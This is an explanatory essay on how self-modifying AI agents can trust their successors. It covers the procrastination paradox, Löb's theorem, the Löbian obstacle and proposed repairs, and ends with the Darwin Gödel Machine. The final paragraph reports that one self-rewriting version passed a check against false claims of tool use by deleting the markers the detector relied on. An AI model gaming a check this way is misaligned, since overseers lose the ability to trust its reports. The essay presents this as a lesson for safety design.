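An AI may also pass a duty to a later version of itself. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to back up her files eventually. The assistant may leave the job to tomorrow's version only if it can prove that someone will make the backup. This rule looks stricter than merely allowing it to wait, but it can fail if the assistant trusts its successors' proofs:

1. Tomorrow's version will either make the backup or leave it to a later version.
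2. It will leave the backup to a later version only if it has proved that someone will make it.
3. Today's version trusts that proof, so it concludes that someone will make the backup either way.
4. It leaves the backup to tomorrow's version.

Every version can reason the same way, so none of them ever backs up the files. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013). A deadline solves it, because if the backup must happen by Friday, Friday's version can't leave it to a later version, and Thursday's version can safely rely on Friday's.

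The assistant went wrong by assuming that whatever its proof system proves is true. Löb's theorem, which caused the wrong choice in the five-and-ten problem, shows that a consistent system can't prove this about itself, because a system that could prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X could prove everything.

However, an AI that demands proof may be unable to trust any successor as capable as itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a model by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in which each agent in a series must prove that building the next one will achieve a goal. Suppose the assistant wants to install a faster version that uses the same proof system. The assistant knows only that the new version will prove each act permissible before doing it. To approve the installation, the assistant must show that these proofs will be correct. By Löb's theorem, it can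 show this about a particular act only if it can already prove that the act is permissible. It would therefore have to check all the new version's acts in advance, which defeats the purpose of a faster version. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an AI considering changes to its own code faces the same difficulty, because it can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent that is part of the world has to treat its future self as just another part of its environment, and that the problem is harder when the successor is more intelligent than its builder.

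One repair gives each successor a weaker proof system. System 1 is system 0 plus the assumption that everything system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An AI that uses system 10 can trust a successor that uses system 9. But the tenth successor uses system 0 and can't approve another, so this repair allows only a limited number of rewrites.

Another repair is to change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three standard assumptions about knowledge that lead to Löb's theorem when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. The assumptions are that the agent knows whatever follows by a simple inference from what it knows, that it knows that it knows these things, and that it knows every theorem of its logic. It shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent as a result,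 and proposes two that avoid the inconsistency. An AI using either logic would still need evidence that a particular successor will behave well.

An engineer can also limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting the successor prove theorems without acting on them, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Under the second restriction, Ruth's assistant could improve how it drafts letters but could not change the check that evaluates them.

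Finally, the AI could stop requiring proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because both depend on assumptions about the environment and the agent's memory. Everitt's realistic agent needs only expected values, although the theorem about it assumes that the agent calculates them correctly. With estimates, small risks add up over repeated rewrites. If each new version has a 99 percent chance of being as trustworthy as the last, and the risks are independent, the chance that a hundred rewrites will all succeed is about 37 percent.

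Researchers have already built systems that replace proof with testing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite itself and tested each new version on programming tasks. The agent's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent.

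In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop claiming that it had run software tools when it hadn't. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers that their detector used to find false claims. Preventing an AI from editing its check is therefore not enough if the AI can still edit the records the check depends on.
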